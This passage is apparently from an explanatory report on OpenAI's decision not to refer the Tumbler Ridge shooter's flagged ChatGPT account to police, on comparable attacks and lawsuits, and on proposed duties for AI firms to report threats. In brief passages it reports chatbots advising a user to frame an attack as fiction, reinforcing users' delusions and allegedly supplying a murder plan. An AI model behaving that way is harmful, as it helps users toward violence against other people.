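Information can move slowly between the United States and Canada. On July 19, 2025, police in Louisville, Kentucky, learned of alleged school shooting threats by a local 15-year-old on Discord, a chat platform. The teenager had been in regular contact with someone in Canada, whom investigators later traced to Sooke, on Vancouver Island. Investigators on the island heard about the case on March 13, 2026, according to the RCMP's *Alleged threats of school shooting* (2026). They opened a criminal investigation, and prosecutors had charged a youth by the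 end of the month. Identifying the person in Canada may account for some of the delay, but the delay was nearly as long as the time between OpenAI's ban and the attack.

A referral might also have failed to match a police file on Van Rootselaar if the two used different names. Police documents also call her Jesse Strang and Jesse Jacobs, and the different names at first led officers to think there were two attackers, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). But somebody would probably have made the connection in a town of 2,400 people where officers had visited the family that spring.

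### What the Bryant case shows about the planning

The best public evidence of when Van Rootselaar planned the attack comes from the American case against James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, who uses female pronouns and goes by Melody. A grand jury indicted her in October for conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country, but no court has convicted her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) explained that the indictment means there is probable cause to pursue the case.

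According to the complaint, Bryant and Van Rootselaar met in 2023 on Omegle, a website that paired strangers for video chats, and used Discord to discuss preparations for the shooting from November 2025 until the day of the attack. *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea* (Owen, 2026) reports that Bryant allegedly advised Van Rootselaar on where to carry out the attack, sent her money for a lighter to set off an explosive device and helped set up an attempted livestream. The complaint also describes Bryant trying to talk her out of the attack, but Bryant allegedly never called the police.

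On January 6, 2026, Van Rootselaar asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. Bryant allegedly replied that she wouldn't tell anyone.

If these dates are right, the preparations that prosecutors describe began about five months after OpenAI closed the first account, and the school may have become the target only around the new year. Officers who visited the shooter's home in June 2025 would probably have found no plan to attack Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, because there probably wasn't one yet. This also makes it less likely that OpenAI had evidence of this particular attack when it decided not to report her.

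But the reference to a mall suggests that she wasn't idly fantasizing in June. Follman reported that the conversations behind the ban were about attacking a famous mall. Van Rootselaar was apparently still considering a mall in January, so she may have kept the idea of a mass shooting for more than half a year and changed only the place. She could also have formed the intention before November, which is only when the messages that prosecutors cite begin.

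Bryant allegedly knew far more than OpenAI's reviewers did in June 2025, including the likely target and, eventually, the day. A call from her in January would have been more useful to the police than a referral from OpenAI the previous summer. According to prosecutors, Van Rootselaar told her the day before the attack that she didn't want to go through with it unless she knew for certain that someone would livestream it. If she meant it, the attack was still in doubt and a visit from the police might have stopped it, though she may only have been putting pressure on Bryant.

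### Whether a 2025 report would have been the missing piece

In June 2025, the RCMP knew Van Rootselaar as a suicidal teenager whose family owned guns, while OpenAI knew her as a user who kept writing about shooting people. The RCMP has publicly said that its visits concerned her mental health, and it has mentioned no threats against strangers. A referral from OpenAI might therefore have been the first sign the police received that she could be dangerous to people outside her home. Officers who had treated her as a patient in need of help might then have considered what she could do with her mother's guns.

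A June report would most plausibly have saved lives by changing the decision to return the seized guns. If the police gave them back in January 2026, the report would have been on file for months when the owner asked for them. The police could have opposed the request, and a judge would have had good reason to listen. But this depends on the relative's date being right and on a returned gun having been used in the attack. If the guns were already back in the cabinet by August 2024, the police would have had to seize them again.

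Tips about online messages sometimes lead to quick action. The RCMP arrested a 14-year-old in Rivers, Manitoba, in March 2026 after the FBI and Interpol alerted it to messages about school attacks in Manitoba and Nova Scotia, according to CBC News' *Manitoba teen accused of planning school attack now charged with conspiracy* (2026). CKOM reported that police allege the boy and a girl in Nova Scotia began talking only at the end of February. But that tip apparently described a joint plan and came a few weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, when police across Canada were watching for another. A report in June 2025 about a lone teenager's scenarios would probably have seemed less urgent.

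The opposing argument is that the authorities had already received stronger warnings than a chat log. Van Rootselaar had tried to start a fire in a house where other people lived. Doctors had treated her for weeks and could question her in person. If these warnings had not kept guns out of the home, a report from OpenAI might not have either, since she could have told an officer that she had been writing a story.

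Police have mishandled more explicit tips. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might shoot people at a school. The FBI never passed the warning to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. British Columbia has also had trouble with returned guns. Vancouver police once seized a gun from a man named Angus Mitchell during a mental health apprehension and returned it several weeks later. After what the department called "tragic incidents" involving him, it had to review how officers had handled the gun.

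Removing the family's guns might not have disarmed Van Rootselaar either. If the RCMP's February statement was right, the main weapon came from an unknown source. In 2025, she also sent Bryant photos of what a retired RCMP weapons officer identified as a KRISS Vector, a submachine gun that Canada banned in 2024. If she had other ways of getting guns, she could have replaced what the police took. But a thorough search might have found such a weapon, and the police would have taken a banned gun in a teenager's hands much more seriously than her conversations.

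The authorities had taken the shooter to hospital and seized guns before the attack, and the record doesn't show that they ignored warnings about her. But she came home and the guns were returned. A report in June 2025 would most likely have led to a similar response, which might have helped for a few weeks. It could have prevented the attack if it had led to a long prohibition on possessing guns or stopped the return of a gun she later used. That is a real possibility, but the public evidence doesn't show that a report would more likely than not have prevented the attack, which is roughly what the families would have to prove in court.

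### A report based on the second account

A later report would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. In the September 2025 exchange that Follman described, Van Rootselaar uploaded a photo of a homemade gun accessory. If the photo was hers, it was evidence that she was working on weapons and could probably get one. The violent scenarios from June did not show that, and it is close to what section 117.04 requires. If OpenAI had also recognized her as the user it banned in June, it could have told the police that she had gone from writing about shootings to making gun parts in about three months.

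From November on, officers might have found much more. By then, according to the complaint, she was discussing the attack with Bryant on Discord. A search could have found hidden guns or parts for the explosive device, and with a separate warrant for her phone, the police could have read the messages. Even a temporary seizure in December might have lasted past the day of the attack two months later, though she could have waited until the seizure ended.

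All of this assumes that somebody at OpenAI read the second account's conversations in time. A report would have been least useful on the day of the attack, February 10. Van Rootselaar was asking ChatGPT about school shootings that day, and the police received the call from the school at about 1:20 p.m. A reviewer in California would have had a few hours at most to read the messages, work out who and where she was, and reach the police detachment in Tumbler Ridge.

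## Other attacks in which the attacker had used ChatGPT

In the first five months of 2025, a soldier blew up a truck in Las Vegas, a gunman opened fire at Florida State University, and a boy stabbed three girls at a school in Finland. According to investigators, all three attackers had used ChatGPT beforehand. The attacks happened before OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account in June of that year. The attackers' conversations passed through OpenAI's systems, so the comparison with Tumbler Ridge depends on whether anyone at the company had looked at them before the attacks.

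### Las Vegas, Florida State University and Pirkkala

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old Army Green Beret, shot himself dead in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries, according to an early report in Fortune (2025). The police learned from a review of his searches after the explosion that he had used ChatGPT. A later story in Fortune (2025) reported that he had asked it about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him public information and warned him against illegal acts, but the reply didn't address whether the company's software had detected his activity.

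A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee on April 17, 2025. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, and said they would seek the death penalty. A local television station obtained Ikner's ChatGPT conversations from the state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones's summary, he had written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens in court to school shooters. About three minutes before the first shots, he asked how to operate his gun, and the chatbot told him.

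OpenAI told WPTV, a Florida station, that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed was the suspect's, and gave the information to the police. Most of the reported questions could have come from a frightened student or someone following a trial in the news, so the software would have had to connect them to detect a threat. The last question was much more alarming in context, but no reviewer could have acted on it in three minutes.

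On May 20, 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had just emailed a manifesto to a newspaper, and *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) concluded from it that he had deliberately targeted girls. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489*, he reportedly wrote in the manifesto that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, so journalists may have learned of this before OpenAI did.

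According to Finnish court documents reported by CNN and cited by Mother Jones, the Finnish attacker used ChatGPT for nearly four months and made hundreds of queries, some about mass killings and hiding evidence. If that is accurate, OpenAI had a much better chance of noticing him than it had with a question asked minutes before a shooting. There is no public sign that OpenAI contacted the Finnish police before the attack. The company had not commented publicly on the case by April 2026, and it didn't answer Mother Jones's question about it.

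### What OpenAI knew before each attack

The table adds the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, one of several later cases.

| Attack | Harm | Known flag or review beforehand | What OpenAI did | Legal result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 1, 2025 | Seven people with minor injuries; attacker dead | None reported | Defended ChatGPT's answers | No trial, because the attacker died |
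| Florida State University, April 17, 2025 | Two killed, six injured | None reported | Identified the account after the attack and told the police | Murder prosecution; criminal investigation of OpenAI; several civil suits |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 20, 2025 | Three girls injured | None reported | No known public comment | Court proceedings in Finland; outcome unclear from English-language reports |
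| Tumbler Ridge, February 10, 2026 | Eight killed, 27 injured; attacker dead | Software flagged the first account, and staff read it and debated a referral | Banned the account in June 2025; contacted the police after the attack | Dozens of civil suits; no ruling on liability |
| University of South Florida, April 2026 | Two students killed | None reported | Not known | Prosecution of the suspect; Florida widened its investigation of OpenAI |

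The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the only one of these attacks in which OpenAI's staff are known to have read the attacker's conversations and discussed calling the police before anyone was hurt. In the other cases, the company can say that it learned the user was dangerous when the public did.

A similar discussion about another attacker could still have taken place and stayed private. The public knows about the June 2025 debate because employees described it to a newspaper. OpenAI's statement on the Florida shooting, like O'Leary's on Van Rootselaar's second account, leaves open whether the software had flagged the account earlier.

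When OpenAI decided in June not to report Van Rootselaar, it had known for more than a month that a man accused of a mass shooting had used ChatGPT. It isn't clear whether the people who made the decision knew about that case or discussed it. If they knew, they had a recent example of what some staff feared. But one such case among hundreds of millions of users would have been very weak evidence of whether this teenager was dangerous.

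### The Florida investigation and lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. But he acknowledged that he didn't know whether OpenAI was criminally liable, and said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

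He has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, going back to March 2024. That period includes June 2025, so the documents should show the threshold for referring users to the police that OpenAI's staff applied to Van Rootselaar. Prosecutors in Florida could learn more about the Tumbler Ridge decision than the Canadian government has, though they may never publish what they learn.

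OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting. In its fullest statement, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

The company has made a similar argument in the civil cases. The widow of a man killed at the university is suing OpenAI, and in August a survivor sued it and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In October OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT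 isn't a product. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December.

On September 28, Kveglis (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that Uthmeier had also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures. Such an order would affect far more than how the company handles threats.

### Later cases

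The closest known parallel to Tumbler Ridge is a stalking case in California. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that it flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. According to her complaint, a human safety team reviewed the account the next day, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and messages naming people he was targeting, and restored it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she also sent the company an abuse report. She says OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. Police eventually arrested the man, who faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

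If these allegations are true, OpenAI's reviewers treated Doe's former boyfriend more leniently than Van Rootselaar, even though his messages named people and an outsider had complained about him. The reports don't mention any debate about calling the police. On April 13, 2026, a judge issued an emergency order to protect Doe, requiring OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI had acted wrongly.

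Less is known about OpenAI's role in other cases. ABA Journal's *Suspect in students' killings asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies* reports that, according to prosecutors, the man accused of killing the two University of South Florida students asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body days before they went missing. A crime writer might ask the same thing, so that question alone would have been weak grounds for a referral. Uthmeier extended his criminal investigation to these killings, according to *Florida Expands Criminal Investigation into ChatGPT* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family.

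In Minnesota, a 19-year-old shot and wounded a student outside a rural school as the wrestling team prepared to leave for a meet, then apparently killed himself. Riedman Report's *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack* draws on about 100 pages of records that a local newspaper obtained. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that the chatbot reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a plan to murder him.

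Google faces a similar accusation over its chatbot Gemini. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself, alleges that Gemini had earlier sent him, armed, on a delusional mission near Miami's airport, where he came close to a mass attack. Google answered that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times. Court Watch reported that Google had asked the court to dismiss the case and that the judge had not yet ruled.

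### Referrals that came before an attack

No public case proves that a company's referral stopped a killing, but two arrests in Florida come close to proving it. The first was of the former Goldman Sachs analyst whom OpenAI reported to the FBI for threatening to murder his former girlfriend. He was already stalking her by then. She had blocked him, but he kept texting from temporary numbers and once sent her the name of her gym while she was inside, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*.

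A deputy who read about two months of his messages to ChatGPT thought they showed rehearsal and planning. Deputies arrested him on May 29, 2026, two days before his deadline if he meant the end of May.

It is harder to say whether he would have attacked her. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns and had gone through a "difficult mental health episode". The judge withheld a formal conviction, with the victim's agreement, and ordered counseling and two years with an ankle monitor in addition to his probation. Even if he never meant to kill her, the referral gave the police evidence against a man who was frightening her.

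The second arrest followed a report by Anthropic. A woman in Bonita Springs who used Claude as a diary allegedly wrote on September 26, 2026 that she would attack the sheriff's office, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026). She later mentioned getting a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers alerted the police, who detained her at home without incident, and court records show a felony charge dated September 30, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

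She may not have intended to attack anyone. Florida prosecutors charged her under a law against written threats that another person may view, so a court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies. The ruling could affect how police handle future referrals, because someone who has only written to a chatbot may not have committed a crime.

There may be other successes that aren't publicly known, since prevented attacks seldom make the news. Some may be among the more than 200 OpenAI referrals that Rijo reported for the third quarter of 2026.

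### What threat assessment specialists have seen

Threat assessment specialists work mostly on cases where nobody has been attacked yet. Several told Mother Jones in the spring of 2026 that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing. One with psychiatric expertise described half a dozen recent cases, most involving possible violence at corporate workplaces. Investigators found the chatbot conversations only after opening the cases for other reasons.

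Those workplace cases point to a gap in what AI companies can see. OpenAI had more than 9 million users on business plans, whose terms largely prevent it from seeing their conversations. It reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI industry source told the magazine that there was "probably no visibility" into an employee who began writing about violence. Employers might not look either, so a warning could go unread for longer than on an ordinary account.

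Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, calls what she sees "facilitated fixation". She said vulnerable people who look for validation of their feelings can now put together a plan in minutes that they could not have made alone. The specialist with psychiatric expertise said that getting technical information also gives insecure people a feeling of power. He thought chatbots could make delusions worse because they collect details about a person and repeat the person's thoughts back to them.

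OpenAI's usual defense, that the information was already public, addresses only part of the problem, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can agree with a user who believes that other people deserve to be hurt. Mother Jones described a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women. Court documents show that he treated ChatGPT as his therapist and closest friend, and used it to defend the way he thought. Livelsberger's known questions, by contrast, were mostly practical, and as a trained soldier, he may have needed little help from a chatbot.

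The specialists' half a dozen cases can't show how often chatbots make users more violent, because the cases are confidential and involve people somebody was already worried about. ChatGPT is also so widely used that some attackers would have used it even if it had no effect on them. One leading practitioner cautioned that individual examples don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, because an attacker's motives are usually complex and have several influences. Van Rootselaar had been in psychiatric treatment and had spent time with violent material elsewhere online, and Ikner had written of suicidal thoughts.

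However, a chatbot's records can contain a warning of an attack even if the chatbot didn't cause it. Many attackers reveal their intentions beforehand, often on social media, which specialists call "leakage." Long conversations with a chatbot may reveal more than a public post, and Mother Jones suggested that they could be even more useful for spotting danger.

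## Whether AI companies should be required by law to report threats

In June 2025 the law left OpenAI largely free to decide whether to tell the police about Van Rootselaar. Privacy law in Canada and the United States normally stops a company from handing over a customer's messages. Exceptions for emergencies allow a company to report but don't require it to.

### What privacy law permits

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA. Section 7(3)(e) lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. Section 7(3)(d) lets a company give personal information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable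 grounds to believe the information relates to a crime somebody has committed or is about to commit.

Section 2702 of the American Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the contents of messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, which leaves out the RCMP. This could be why OpenAI's reports went to the FBI, where Solomon told senators they were sent, though the company hasn't given that reason. Judge Corley has left open whether the Act covers ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI has more freedom to call Canadian police directly.

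OpenAI's "credible and imminent" threshold closely resembles these emergency exceptions. If its lawyers modeled the threshold on them, the word "imminent" had a legal purpose. An attack with no date may not be an emergency, and writing violent scenarios usually isn't a crime, so OpenAI could have had real doubts about whether Canadian law let it report Van Rootselaar. A regulator probably wouldn't have punished a good-faith warning, but a legal duty to report would remove the doubt, because PIPEDA also permits any disclosure that another law requires.

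The Canadian rules may change. The federal government introduced a privacy bill in June 2026, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026).

### Duties to report that already exist

The best-known duty to protect strangers comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

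In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The psychologist in the case had told the police, but his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Even so, people often cite the case in support of reporting threats to the police.

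California later narrowed the duty. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Another California statute requires therapists to report such patients to local police within 24 hours, after which the patient loses the right to have guns for five years. If Canada had a similar rule for chatbots, a report could have had a lasting effect on a teenager in a house with guns, but Van Rootselaar would have had to threaten an identifiable victim for the rule to apply.

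In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what a defendant had told him, although lawyer-client privilege, an even stronger form of confidentiality, covered the conversation. The defendant, charged with a violent sexual assault, had told the psychiatrist, hired by his own lawyer, about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The psychiatrist feared that the sentencing judge would never hear about this. The court told judges to ask whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger is imminent.

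The court did not create a duty to warn anyone. It treated a threat as "imminent" if it created a sense of urgency, even if the urgency concerned some time in the future. Under that test, a gap of eight months would not automatically rule out disclosure. The conversations from June 2025 might instead have been too unclear to justify it, since a scenario about a famous mall could have been a fantasy.

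Online companies in the United States and Canada are already required by law to report child sexual abuse material, though not to look for it. In the United States, a provider that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A very large provider that knowingly fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation. OpenAI's published figures show that it made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, when it decided not to report Van Rootselaar.

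The duty to report child sexual abuse material is easier to apply than a duty to report threats, because possessing the material is already a crime and software can recognize copies of known images. Companies still make mistakes, however. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that Google had flagged a father who photographed his sick toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A reviewer assessing a threat has to predict what someone will do, which leaves much more room for error.

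The European Union has gone further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It's unclear whether this covers chatbots, because a hosting service is defined as one that stores information at a user's request, but a saved ChatGPT conversation might qualify. The duty begins only when the company becomes aware of such information, so it would have done little about the boy in Pirkkala unless OpenAI had seen his messages.

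### Canada's online harms bill

After the shooting, Canadian politicians promised to make technology companies report threats, and Altman agreed to help develop recommendations for a federal duty to report. On June 10, 2026, the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which doesn't contain such a duty. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, with power over large social media services and chatbots.

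The bill would almost certainly cover ChatGPT. It defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that can hold human-like conversations and simulate a continuing relationship, such as friendship or therapy. The government would set the minimum number of users for the rules to apply, and could add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk.

Under Section 17, the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines must also cover what information the company should provide and how. Before issuing them, the Commission must consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner.

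The word "should" makes this a recommendation. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, told Sharma that the federal government preferred guidelines.

The wording of section 17 would still allow much earlier reports than OpenAI's threshold. It doesn't mention imminence, and in Canadian law "reasonable grounds to suspect" requires only a realistic possibility, a lower standard than "reasonable grounds to believe". The Commission could recommend reporting only some of the cases that fit section 17, and it would probably need to, because a great many violent conversations raise a possible risk.

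Other parts of the bill are binding. Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person. This might have helped Van Rootselaar, if she wanted help. But a user could easily avoid the interruption by presenting an attack as fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to do.

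Section 52 lets the Commission require further measures for the same situations. The Commission could perhaps use this power to order companies to call the police, but that seems to conflict with the choice of guidelines in section 17. The bill also requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing police guidelines, but doesn't specifically require this for regulations under section 52, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of police reports when they wrote section 52.

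The bill is not yet law. The Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticized the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. One MP had defended this by claiming that answering them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages. Geist raised the issue again when he testified on December 1 (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

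By December 5 the committee had one day of testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge in his testimony, but the debate has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. Miller said he was open to amendments, so the committee could still add a reporting duty. If the bill passes, the government must still choose when it takes effect, and the Commission must then write its guidelines.

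### Other proposals

Taylor Owen, whom the government had appointed to its online safety panel, and Helen Hayes, a colleague at McGill, sent ministers a brief on February 24, the day OpenAI's team came to Ottawa. The brief, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), asked the government to bring chatbots under a new regulator. Companies would have to explain how they flag conversations and when they go to the police, assess the risks of violence and self-harm, and publish plans for reducing those risks. They would face penalties if they failed to do so.

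Owen and Hayes opposed starting with mandatory police reports. They called such reports a last resort that works only once harm is close, and wanted the law to address how companies design their chatbots. They thought OpenAI's worry about sending officers to a young person's door was "not entirely unreasonable", but objected to the company making that choice alone.

American lawmakers have concentrated on problems other than reporting threats to the police. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts state and federal chatbot bills into six groups, such as age checks, data protection and telling users that they are talking to a machine. Police reporting isn't one of the groups, although a bill could include it under "content safety & harm prevention".

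California's 2025 law SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly (2026). A later bill would go further by stopping the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed a credible expression of crisis and decided what to do, according to another Assembly analysis. A similar pause for threats against others would involve a person early, but the company would still decide whether to tell the police.

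| Law or proposal | Who must act | What they must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California therapist law | Licensed psychotherapists | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | Local police | Within 24 hours |
| US child abuse material law | Online service providers | Material they know about | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
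| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services | Suspected crimes threatening life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly |
| Bill C-34, section 17 | Large chatbot and social media services (guidelines only) | Content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury | RCMP | No deadline in the bill |
| British Columbia's request | AI companies | Violent content | Police | No deadline reported |
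| Owen and Hayes | Consumer chatbot companies | Safety procedures and risk assessments, not individual users | A federal regulator | No deadline proposed |

### A worked example of false alarms

Any duty to report must account for how few users are planning an attack. In the illustrative calculation below, the figure of 800 million ChatGPT users comes from Mother Jones, and every other number is invented.

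Suppose that 80 of those users are planning a killing this year, and that the software flags 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 79 of the 80 planners and about 800,000 people who aren't planning anything, which is 0.1% of 800 million. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be planning a killing. If a law required companies to send every automated flag to the police, almost all of the reports would be false alarms.

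Human review would greatly reduce the number of false alarms sent to the police. If reviewers checked 800,000 cases and correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms, but also dismissed one real planner in ten, they would report about 8,000 harmless people and 71 planners. At ten minutes per case, the reviews would take about 133,000 hours, or nearly 80 people working full time for a year. At $100,000 per person, this would cost about $8 million.

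| Method | Harmless people reported | Planners reported | Planners missed | Chance that a reported person is a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 800,000 | 79 | 1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Software, then reviewers | 8,000 | 71 | 9 | About 1 in 110 |
| Software, then more cautious reviewers | 80,000 | 78 | 2 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Software, reviewers, then specialists | 400 | 64 | 16 | About 1 in 7 |

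The third row shows what might happen if a law punished companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much. Reviewers would report any doubtful case. In this example, they dismiss 90% of the false alarms and only 1% of the real cases that reach them. They find seven more planners than the reviewers in the second row, but report 72,000 more harmless people.

In the last row, threat assessment specialists spend two hours on each case referred by the ordinary reviewers. They dismiss 95% of the remaining false alarms and, by mistake, one planner in ten. This takes another nine or ten full-time staff. Police would receive far more reliable reports, but a total of 16 of the 80 planners would go unreported, because each extra stage of review is another chance to dismiss someone like Van Rootselaar.

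The example overstates how many attackers the software would catch, because many never tell a chatbot what they intend. It also wrongly treats every report about anyone else as wasted. Some of the 8,000 might be suicidal, or might be threatening a former partner without planning to kill anyone, and a careful visit could help them or the person they were frightening.

The numbers look more manageable for one country. If 2% of users live in Canada, Canada's share of the second row is about 160 false alarms and one or two real planners a year, or roughly three reports a week. Canadian police could probably handle that many, but they could not do much with the 16,000 reports that the software alone would produce.

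### Arguments for and against a duty

The usual argument for a legal duty to report is that OpenAI shouldn't decide for itself when the public needs protection, since it bears little of the risk and has a commercial interest in keeping users' trust. A law would also bind its competitors. If one had been in place, the employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar could have told their leaders that the law required it.

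Parliament would have to set a threshold for reporting. If the law had required reports only for credible and imminent threats, OpenAI's leaders could still have decided not to report in June 2025 and defended that decision as legal. A legal duty would have made a difference only with a lower threshold, and the number of false alarms would then become the main problem.

The broadest objection to mandatory reporting is privacy. Owen and Hayes warned that it would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 8 of the Charter protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's effect on Charter rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), explains that a law authorizing a state search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

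Supporters can reply that OpenAI already scans conversations and that a duty could apply only to what its staff have read. Bill C-34 has a similar limit, since under section 12 companies don't have to search for harmful content. But this limit may not hold in practice, because section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill, and it can't do so unless software checks every message. This checking is less intrusive than a report, because no person needs to read the conversation, but the same software could easily be used to identify users if Parliament later added a duty to report them.

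The Epoch Times opinion column *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argued that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue would push AI companies to disclose more conversations to the police. Section 17 contains only guidelines, so the argument is more convincing as a warning about turning them into a duty than as a criticism of the section itself. Parliament could reduce the pressure to disclose by penalizing companies that have no proper review process and protecting those that make reasonable decisions in good faith, whether or not they report the user.

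Canada's federal and provincial privacy regulators investigated how OpenAI built and deployed two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but did not consider when the company should refer a user to the police. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reported on May 6 that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from the internet and had not obtained valid consent. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026), the federal commissioner, considered the complaint well founded but conditionally resolved because OpenAI had agreed to changes. The regulators also thought many users probably didn't understand that human trainers might read their conversations. Such users would be even less likely to expect a police officer to read them.

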